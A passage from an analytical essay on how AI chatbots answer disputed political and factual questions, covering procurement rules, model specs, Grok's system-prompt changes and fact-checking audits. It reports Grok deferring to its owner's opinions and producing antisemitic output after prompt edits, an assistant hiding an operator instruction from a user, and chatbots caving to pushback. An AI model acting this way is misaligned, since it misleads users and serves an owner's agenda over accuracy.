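
The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. GSA also capped what a contractor could owe for removing a model at 25% of the affected order.

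However, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. Contractors also have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias. The written duty is weaker than in the drafts, but officials have more discretion. A company that doesn't know which answers could lead to a suspension may avoid more subjects than a clear rule would require.

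GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and still plans formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon kept the original language. Its 20 October memo gives buyers contract templates for enforcing both principles and states that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

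It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed the answers ordinary users get. If a developer trains one model for all its customers, a condition meant for federal agencies could affect everyone. Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, while the administration was attacking "woke AI" and its AI adviser was accusing the company of pushing liberal ideology. But Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the company had been training its model to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason. *Moody* doesn't settle the legal question either, because it concerned states regulating private platforms, not a government choosing what to buy.

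### Missouri and the European Union

A conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the results. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies' chatbots worked. He also suggested that the companies could lose their legal immunity as "neutral publishers", although Section 230 doesn't require neutrality.

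A ranking like this depends mostly on value judgments, including which of a president's words and actions should count. An assistant could have listed the relevant facts about each president and left the order to the user. But such caution might not have protected a company, since Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to produce a ranking.

If courts treat chatbot output as speech, *Moody* would give the companies a strong argument against any attempt to punish them for the answers. But responding to a demand for records still costs money, and a company can avoid the next demand by making its model's answers more favorable to the politician concerned. Missouri complained of much the same kind of pressure from federal officials when it sued them in *Murthy*.

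The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but it doesn't specify which political claims are true. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Defenders of free expression worry that companies facing such large fines will restrict more than they need to, especially when the duty is as vague as reducing a risk to public debate.

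Companies can resist European pressure. Google announced in early 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into Search and YouTube in EU countries, according to *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*. European duties apply most clearly to an assistant that is part of a large platform, as Grok is on X. These duties can conflict with American demands. For example, a company might change a model to satisfy European regulators and then have to disclose that change to an American agency, which could treat it as evidence of bias.

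### Grok's changed instructions

An owner can change an assistant's answers without a contract or lawsuit. A chatbot's answers depend on its training and on a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Staff can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues link those replies to a change in the system prompt. xAI again called the change unauthorized and began publishing Grok's prompts.

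The changes that July were deliberate. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing political violence as more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were "politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims, but later blamed the posts on a separate update that, for 16 hours, had restored old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Those instructions led Grok to copy extremist users.

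The instructions also changed Grok's ordinary political answers. The New York Times asked versions of Grok with different prompts 41 political questions for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, though some answers on social issues had moved left. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead.

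Those results show that an owner can change an answer precisely, and that a broad instruction can go badly wrong. They also show why publishing prompts is useful, since outsiders could compare Grok's behaviour with the instructions in force that day. If a company changed the answers through retraining, outsiders would have no such text to check.

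## Writing rules for disputed questions

A system prompt like Grok's can cover politics in a few lines. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much longer statements of how their models should behave, and Google and Meta have issued shorter guidance. A developer that writes its rules in advance has to decide how its model should treat a kind of question before it knows which party a particular answer will help.

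OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) covers disputed questions in a chapter called "Seek the truth together". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more detailed rules on politics. For Grok, the table uses *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the July 2025 system prompt, and one line that xAI added days later.

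| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions | Emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support | Be accurate and comprehensive on any topic | Make "politically incorrect" claims if the empirical evidence is good |
| Open questions | Express uncertainty and present the significant views | Present several views where there is no empirical consensus | Search for sources that represent all parties |
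| Value questions | Give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights violations | Present several views where there is no moral consensus | Look for a non-partisan view, even if the user demands a partisan one |
| Volunteering opinions | Never steer the user towards an agenda | Avoid unsolicited political opinions | No rule against it, but views must be Grok's own |
| Loaded wording | Avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone | Prefer neutral terms | Not addressed |
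| Refusal | Never avoid a topic just because it is controversial | Make the best case for most viewpoints on request | Not addressed |

Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should give a balanced account of the main views on contested public topics unless the user requests one side. The system prompt that Meta suggested for Llama 4 in April 2025 included instructions not to refuse political requests and to help users express their opinions, but no guidance on how to tell a settled question from an open one.

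OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most points. The difficulties appear when two of a company's own rules apply to the same answer.

### Correcting people without pressing them

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first Model Spec, from May 2024. In one of the spec's examples, a user thought the Earth was flat. The approved reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant wasn't there to persuade anyone.

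OpenAI has since moved away from that. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced "Seek the truth together". By October, OpenAI wanted straightforward answers, without "false neutrality", wherever no valid opposing view exists. But the model still shouldn't "try to persuade the user" unless the user asks for an argument, for example by writing "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

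Anthropic has a similar difficulty. It wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, but it has also trained its models on the idea that it is not their place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

Suppose a parent writes, "We're skipping the measles vaccine because it causes autism. Help me write to the school." The parent hasn't asked whether the claim is true, but writing the letter without comment would leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected, and OpenAI's honesty rules forbid deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A lecture would break the rule against persuasion. The most sensible reading of both companies' rules is that the assistant should correct the claim once, briefly and with evidence, and debate it further only if the parent wants to.

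That restraint has a drawback, since the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories took three rounds of argument, which few believers would ask for. It still seems worthwhile, because a model that argues uninvited will also do so when it is wrong, and it can be just as persuasive then.

Under another of Anthropic's traits, Claude should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This suits questions about values, but it can go wrong on a settled question if one party has adopted the false answer, because the true answer will then sound partisan. The January 2026 constitution limits Claude's reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution is the final authority, so Claude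 should give the accurate answer even when it sounds partisan.

Anthropic leaves another conflict unresolved. It trained Claude not to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but it also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A good persuasive essay may make that case and also unduly alter readers' views, and Anthropic doesn't explain when influence becomes undue.

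### Instructions that lean one way

xAI had removed a line about "politically incorrect" claims after Grok's antisemitic posts, but the Grok 4 prompt contained a stricter version, which required empirical evidence instead of anecdotes. That is a good standard, but it ought to apply to every claim. An instruction that mentions only politically incorrect ones encourages the model to look for them.

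The same prompt kept the warning about media bias and extended it to X users, but not to politicians, companies or governments. A fairer instruction would be to check any subjective claim, whoever made it.

Grok 4 also tended to look up its owner's opinions. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

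OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that other companies can override when they build products on its models. In one of the Model Spec's examples, such a company tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it answers "No" without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the company changed the default.

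OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness or objectivity, so that neither changes with the tone of a conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That promise covers people who use ChatGPT, but not those who use the same model in another developer's product. Anthropic's political rules likewise apply on its own platforms but not to companies that build on Claude.

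These documents keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which many disputed questions contain ("Why did they hide the link between vaccines and autism?").

### Wikipedia's due weight rule

When a topic has several sides, OpenAI tells its models to divide attention according to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict. If 40% of the public believes a claim that almost no research supports, a model would give the claim two-fifths of its answer if it went by acceptance, but only a sentence if it went by evidence.

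Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with this problem since 2001 under a policy called neutral point of view. Editors must fairly represent the significant views found in reliable sources. Under the "due weight" rule, they give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources and ignore how popular it is with the public or among themselves.

In 2003, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales gave a test for whether a view belongs in an article. If most experts hold the view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If neither is possible, the view doesn't belong in the main article, even if it is true. Under this rule, the article on the Earth doesn't have to weigh flat-Earth arguments.

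Under the policy, editors also may not present an established fact as somebody's opinion. Writing "scientists believe that the Earth is round" violates the policy as much as stating a contested claim as fact.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) tested the policy by comparing nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats on average, but the difference was smaller in articles that volunteers had revised many times. So the policy seems to work partly because people who disagree keep editing each other's sentences. An assistant writes its answer in seconds, without edits from people who disagree with it.

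Due weight also depends on which sources count as reliable, and conservatives have long complained that Wikipedia's editors exclude too many right-wing outlets. The complaint matters less when the sources are scientific reviews rather than newspapers. Due weight is an even weaker guide on value questions, because the number of published articles defending a moral position doesn't show how good the position is.

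### A procedure for answering

The five steps below combine the companies' rules with Wikipedia's and with what happened on the platforms. No company has adopted or tested all five together. The table marks the steps that go beyond the published rules.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the question into factual and value parts | OpenAI has separate rules for factual and moral questions. Dividing a mixed question is synthesis. |
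| 2. State the evidence and how firm it is | OpenAI's rules on uncertainty and Wikipedia's due weight |
| 3. Attribute and date the sources | Wikipedia requires attribution. Dating every disputed verdict is synthesis, prompted by Facebook's reversal on the lab leak. |
| 4. Give each serious position in terms its holders accept | Anthropic's rules |
| 5. Say what would change the answer | Synthesis, based on the Oversight Board's advice to review banned claims regularly |

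For the fourth step, Anthropic borrows a standard called the Ideological Turing Test. An assistant passes if people who hold a view would recognise its description of that view as their own and support it.

OpenAI's advice on uncertainty needs an addition to work for the second step. The company ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. This ranking works for questions with known answers, but it omits the best reply to an open question, which is an accurate account of what people know and don't know.

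Few answers need all five steps at length. Answering a settled question may take two sentences, and an assistant can leave out the sources and opposing arguments unless the user wants them.

### Vaccines and autism

Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question. The assistant can answer it without discussing school vaccine mandates, which are partly a question of values, unless the user raises them.

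The evidence against a link between childhood vaccines and autism is firm. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, described 12 children, and The Lancet retracted it in 2010. For a 2019 study, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The true rate among vaccinated children could plausibly be between 15% lower and 2% higher. In 2025 Niklas Andersson and colleagues reported on 1.2 million Danish children and found no rise in autism with greater exposure to the aluminium in early-childhood vaccines.

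Until November 2025 an assistant could also cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose website stated that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November the agency rewrote the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency said in a footnote that it had kept the old heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

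Under the new wording, no claim that one thing doesn't cause another could count as evidence-based, not even "bread does not cause autism." Research can show that an effect is below a certain size, as the Danish study did, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero.

OpenAI tells its models to use reliable sources, but its rules don't explain what to do when one of those sources reverses itself. An assistant that searched the web and trusted the CDC above everyone else could have changed its answer about vaccines and autism overnight. An assistant should first check whether the evidence has changed or only the wording. The CDC had no new study showing that vaccines cause autism, and the order to change the wording came from a politician. The assistant should then check whether other bodies that review the same evidence still agree with each other. In December 2025 a World Health Organization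 expert committee reported on 31 recent studies and again found no causal link.

The assistant should therefore still answer "no", but also mention the CDC's page, say when it changed, and explain why the answer doesn't follow it. Otherwise, a user who found the page later might conclude that the assistant had hidden it. The answer would change if several large studies by independent groups found more autism among vaccinated children than among otherwise similar unvaccinated children.

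A developer that treats an official body as a guide to the evidence, rather than as the evidence itself, could use that distinction to ignore any agency it dislikes. The distinction is fair only if the developer also applies it to official changes it welcomes.

### The origin of Covid-19

In January 2025, after years without a position, the CIA announced that a laboratory origin for Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. It had low confidence in this judgement and pointed to no new evidence. To be consistent and fair, an assistant should treat the announcement as it treated the CDC's page. It should report the announcement with its date, but not change its answer much because of it.

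"Did Covid-19 come from a lab?" can mean that a natural virus escaped from a lab or that the virus was engineered. Facebook confused these two claims in its ban. The main alternative to both is that an infected animal passed the virus to people, probably at a market in Wuhan.

There is some evidence that the COVID-19 pandemic began at the Huanan market. Michael Worobey and colleagues (2022) found that the earliest known patients tended to live close to the market, including patients with no known connection to it. The market sold live wild mammals, and swabs from its stalls contained the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have missed early cases elsewhere because they were looking for links to the market.

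The case for a laboratory accident also starts with geography, because the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an unfunded proposal to alter such viruses. China has not released the records that could clear it. But nobody has shown that the institute had the Covid-19 virus, or one close enough to be its direct ancestor, before the outbreak.

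In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it had requested. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts put the chance of a natural origin at 77% on average. US intelligence agencies remained divided, and most had low confidence in their conclusions.

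A fair short answer about the origin of COVID-19 is that nobody knows, but the published scientific evidence leans towards an animal and some intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Here, though, a percentage with a named source would be more useful than "probably", which one reader might take to mean 55% and another 95%.

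Wikipedia's due weight rule can't be used to decide how much attention to give the agencies, because it favours published research and the agencies may know things that scientists don't. The assistant should tell the user that the agencies have kept most of their evidence secret, so outsiders can't check it.

The fifth step is most useful on open questions like this one. Finding genetic traces of a close ancestor of the virus on a farm that supplied the market would greatly strengthen the case for an animal origin. Laboratory records showing that the institute had a nearly identical virus in 2019 would do the same for an accident. A user who knows which evidence would matter can judge new reports without asking the assistant again.

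### Whether to cut immigration

People seldom ask about immigration in neutral terms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives test questions from both sides, such as one about "racist border militarization" and another that begins "Our country is being invaded". The assistant should give both askers the same facts. OpenAI warns against putting the user's phrase in scare quotes, which dismisses their view, and against repeating and amplifying the phrase.

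A poor answer to "Should immigration be cut?" might read:

> Immigration is a complex issue with strong feelings on both sides. Some people fear losing their jobs or their culture, while others value diversity. Studies show that immigration boosts the economy. In the end, it's up to you to decide.

This answer contains no refusal, opinion or obviously loaded word, so it could pass a quick check against most of the companies' rules. But it describes one side by its fears and the other by its values, then presents the evidence as supporting the second. It doesn't name or date the studies. It also cites a gain for the whole economy, which doesn't answer a worker's question about their own wages.

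A better answer would be longer:

> That depends on which kinds of immigration you mean and whose interests you put first. If you're asking about the United States, a 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences found little effect on average wages over ten years or more. Any losses fell mainly on earlier immigrants and people who hadn't finished high school. New immigrants often cost state and local governments more than they paid in taxes, but their children were among the strongest contributors as adults. People who want less immigration often argue that a country owes most to its own lower-paid workers, and that citizens have a right to decide who joins them and how fast their towns change. People who want to keep or raise current levels often argue that an ageing country needs workers, that families should be able to live together, and that people fleeing danger deserve a chance.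 Research on more recent arrivals could change the findings on wages and taxes, but it can't determine how you should weigh these arguments.

The better answer still has weaknesses. The review is ten years old, and its findings may not apply to people who have arrived since 2021. The answer covers wages and taxes but leaves out crime and housing, and a critic could reasonably object to that emphasis. The assistant could reduce this problem by asking which effects the user cares about. The developer also can't tell from the text alone whether the second paragraph is fair, and would have to show each half to people who hold the view it describes.

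### Permitted answers and reasonable ones

Forum AI argues that model specifications share a weakness with the platforms' takedown rules, because they focus on whether an answer is permitted instead of what will happen and who will be affected if the model gives it. The essay favors a "window of reason", an idea from its author's colleague Robbie Goldfarb. Under this approach, a developer would worry less about whether an answer complies with a policy and more about whether qualified experts would consider it reasonable in that context.

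The poor answer on immigration, "Studies show that immigration boosts the economy", supports the objection. A reviewer with a checklist might pass it, but a labour economist would probably reject it as too vague to be useful.

The objection is less fair to the rules as a whole. Most of the clauses in "Seek the truth together" describe what a good answer contains, and OpenAI adds examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI also concedes that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters, such as communicating uncertainty well. It defends having such rules by arguing that if a model were told only to be "helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate. A company with published rules also has to change them openly.

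Expert judgement would lose that advantage unless the experts wrote down their reasons. Forum AI's own scoring standards are also written rules, but each covers a single subject, and people who know the subject helped write it. That makes them better than a general clause about "reliable sources".

How much experts can help also depends on the question. On whether vaccines cause autism, experts' answers would fall in a narrow range, and an answer outside it would almost certainly be wrong. On immigration, economists can judge the sentences about wages, but they have no special authority on what a country owes to people who want to move there.

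The range of expert views can be too narrow on open questions. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. The letter did not disclose that one of its organizers led a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute. A developer that had chosen its panel from those scientists would have ruled out a laboratory accident a year before Facebook did.

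## Testing whether the answers are accurate

Testing an assistant's accuracy requires comparing its answers with reference answers. When a claim is disputed, people who reject the assistant's answer will often reject the reference answer too. A critic who thinks PolitiFact favours Democrats would take a chatbot's close agreement with PolitiFact as a sign that the chatbot also favours Democrats.

Testers have tried to get around this by asking more than one professional, comparing models with each other, or using only claims that are provably false, and the final score means something different in each case.

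### When fact-checkers disagree

The largest study of chatbot fact-checks is *Fact-checking using AI* (2026) by Renault and colleagues. According to Wack and Warren, its September 2026 version draws on more than 1.5 million requests to Grok, whose users leaned Republican, and Perplexity, whose users leaned Democratic. In an earlier version, Renault and colleagues reported that users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate.

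To measure accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

No chatbot could have come close to 100% on this test, so Grok's 57.9% is better than it looks. Suppose each professional is right about 72% of posts, can answer only "true" or "false", and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two of them will both be right on 52% of posts and both wrong on 8%, so they will agree on about 60%. A chatbot that was always right would agree with each of them only 72% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% would mean that it was right about 68% of the time, slightly less often than a professional.

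Those assumptions are generous, because if Grok had learned the professionals' mistakes from their articles, it would agree with them more often without being more accurate. The study therefore shows that Grok agreed with the professionals about as much as they agreed with each other, but not how often any of them were right. Separate results for the posts on which all three professionals agreed would be more informative, because an error there would be harder to excuse.

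The sample is also small. In the earlier version, which used 100 posts, agreement with the professionals was 54.5% for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity, significantly below the 64.0% among the professionals themselves. Grok's shortfall went from 9.5 points in that version to 1.4 in the later one, so neither figure is very reliable.

Researchers have since tested models newer than Grok-3. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. It concluded that even models with reasoning and web search need curated evidence to fact-check reliably. Most of the claims were older than the tests, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that models could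 do worse on breaking news.

Lenz Research measured whether models agreed with each other, which doesn't require a reference answer. According to Particle's *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* (2026), Lenz gave 1,000 user-submitted claims to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonar Pro and two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, one with web search. At least one model gave a different verdict on 672 of the claims.

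That sounds worse than it is, because one model differing from the rest was enough to count as disagreement. If each of five models independently gave the usual verdict 80% of the time, all five would give it on only 33% of claims. It is more troubling that on about 343 claims, the verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale. At least one model must have been badly wrong about each of those claims, unless the claim was ambiguous.

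*Althea* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5, reached the correct verdict on all ten claims and Perplexity missed two. Ten claims are too few to rank the two chatbots, because one that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts.

### Audits of the chatbots people use

Four groups have tested the chatbots' public versions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, worked with NPR, the American public radio network, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own fact-checks. NewsGuard also audited answers about the US midterm elections for Politico, as described in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU),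 an association of public broadcasters, announced the latest European study of news answers with the BBC in October 2025 (EBU, 2025).

| Audit | Sample | Who ran it, and their interest | What the questions leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, six chatbots | A nonprofit broadcaster and a company that sells ratings of news sites | True stories, and any language but English |
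| Full Fact, August 2026 | False claims and fake images circulating online | A charity that takes donations, with its own fact-checks as the reference | Claims it chose not to check |
| NewsGuard in Politico, September 2026 | 168 answers, seven chatbots | NewsGuard, which sells a $4.95-a-month tool that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini | Election topics unrelated to 12 partisan sites |
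| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | More than 3,000 answers, four assistants, 14 languages | Public broadcasters that want regulators to act on AI companies | Anything but current news |

NPR and NewsGuard chose stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and asked about each one neutrally ("did this happen?") and then as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). NPR checked whether each answer opened by getting the facts right or challenging the false premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled".

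The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories on average. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, all six chatbots rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed it. The average debunking rate roughly matches NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January.

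The "muddled" answers are the hardest to score. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, but this defense is weak when the caution comes after five paragraphs that treat the story as genuine. Google also objected that people rarely ask such questions, which is a fair point because the audit can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

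The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the false stories and Bing's failed to debunk most of them, with DuckDuckGo's in between. NPR also compared both kinds of AI answer with ordinary search results, counting an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, and the summaries failed more often. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, so one sound article was enough to pass. This lenient standard makes the chatbots' advantage over the links more impressive, and it may partly explain why the summaries did worse than the links.

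The audit's biggest gap is that every story was false, although about half the posts people ask Grok to check appear to be true. An assistant that denied everything would have earned a perfect score. Adding 15 surprising but true stories would have exposed that kind of assistant.

Full Fact found that several models gave it misinformation about fake images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after it published its fact-checks. Publishing a correction therefore doesn't ensure that chatbots will give accurate answers.

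For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a broader project, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the main falsehood on the sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated rules as current or applied rules from one part of the UK to all four nations. An audit of viral falsehoods would miss these errors, which could still cause someone to lose a benefit or a vote.

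In the broadcasters' study, the error rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries graded answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in mid-2025. They found a major accuracy problem in 20% of the answers and at least one "significant issue" of any kind in 45%. With lesser faults included, the figure was 81%, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* presented the 45% as the share of answers with errors, but many of those answers had sourcing problems, which affected 31% of all answers. Poor sourcing was also the main reason Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

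The broadcasters could benefit from a high figure, since assistants summarize their journalism and compete for their audience. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that they were still citing the 45% at a United Nations event in July 2026. They had collected the answers a year earlier, so the figure is best read as a measurement of mid-2025 products.

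Most of these tests ask a question once and grade the reply, so they don't measure whether an assistant keeps its answer when a user argues. An assistant that answers correctly and then backs down would pass all four audits. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) covers a report that found that chatbots gave way on climate change when users pushed back.

### Which sources the answers use

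An answer can be accurate and still rely on a source that the reader would distrust if they knew who ran it. NewsGuard's midterm audit checked whether AI assistants cited partisan sites that pose as local news. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The share of answers citing these sites ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

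Readers can't identify these sites by their names. American Independent Media runs one of them, The Alaska Independent, whose website was registered in May 2026, ahead of a close Senate race. The site has no connection with the Juneau Independent, the local news outlet that investigated it. A Republican-aligned group runs The Alaska Navigator.

The prompts involved 12 sites that NewsGuard had picked, so 48.2% probably overstates how often such sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions. The audit also didn't establish that the answers were false. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so even a chatbot with no political preference would find more of their articles. Whether or not chatbots have a preference, a developer could fix the clearest fault,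 the missing disclosure, by having the assistant name a site's owner when it cites the site.

Grok often gives readers no source to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers to verification requests linked to or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Even when an assistant cites a source, the source may not support the claim. NPR reported that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

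The choice of sources can also affect accuracy. In NPR's audit, Claude cited state-aligned media more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in those that succeeded. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a similar concern from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. Answers about news in other languages can also suffer from a lack of local sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a test of six chatbots on BBC news from six regions, in which nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English and English Wikipedia came first. Disputes among Wikipedia's editors over which outlets are reliable can therefore affect answers in languages those editors may not read.

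Assistants also depend on fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during that year's war in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated images but in other cases answered correctly and cited professionals such as Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He added that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If Meta's cuts leave fewer professionals publishing fact-checks, other companies' assistants may get worse as well.

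### Abstention and calibration

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because a guess has some chance of being right, unlike "I don't know". Lenz Research appears to have gone further by removing the "Abstain" option from its test. In a Hacker News discussion (2026), a commenter who seems to have run the test wrote that the testers did this because some models used the option heavily, apparently to avoid hard questions. Another commenter objected that removing it made the results misleading. Forcing a verdict shows what a model would guess, but not whether the model could identify its answer as a guess.

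An assistant can also fail by being too cautious. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the broadcasters' study lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, along with an over-confident tone. Testers should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The rate varies widely among leading models, so a high one isn't inevitable.

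The rate can mislead on its own, as two imaginary assistants show. Each answers 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Assistant B | 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% |

Assistant A's rate is six times as high, but it gives only two more wrong answers and 30 more right ones. Most users would be better off with Assistant A. The rate can also be measured only on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how a model handles a rumour that nobody has checked yet.

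The best balance between answering and declining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a test gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The heavier penalty seems more suitable for disputed facts, since people tend to believe an assistant's wrong verdicts.

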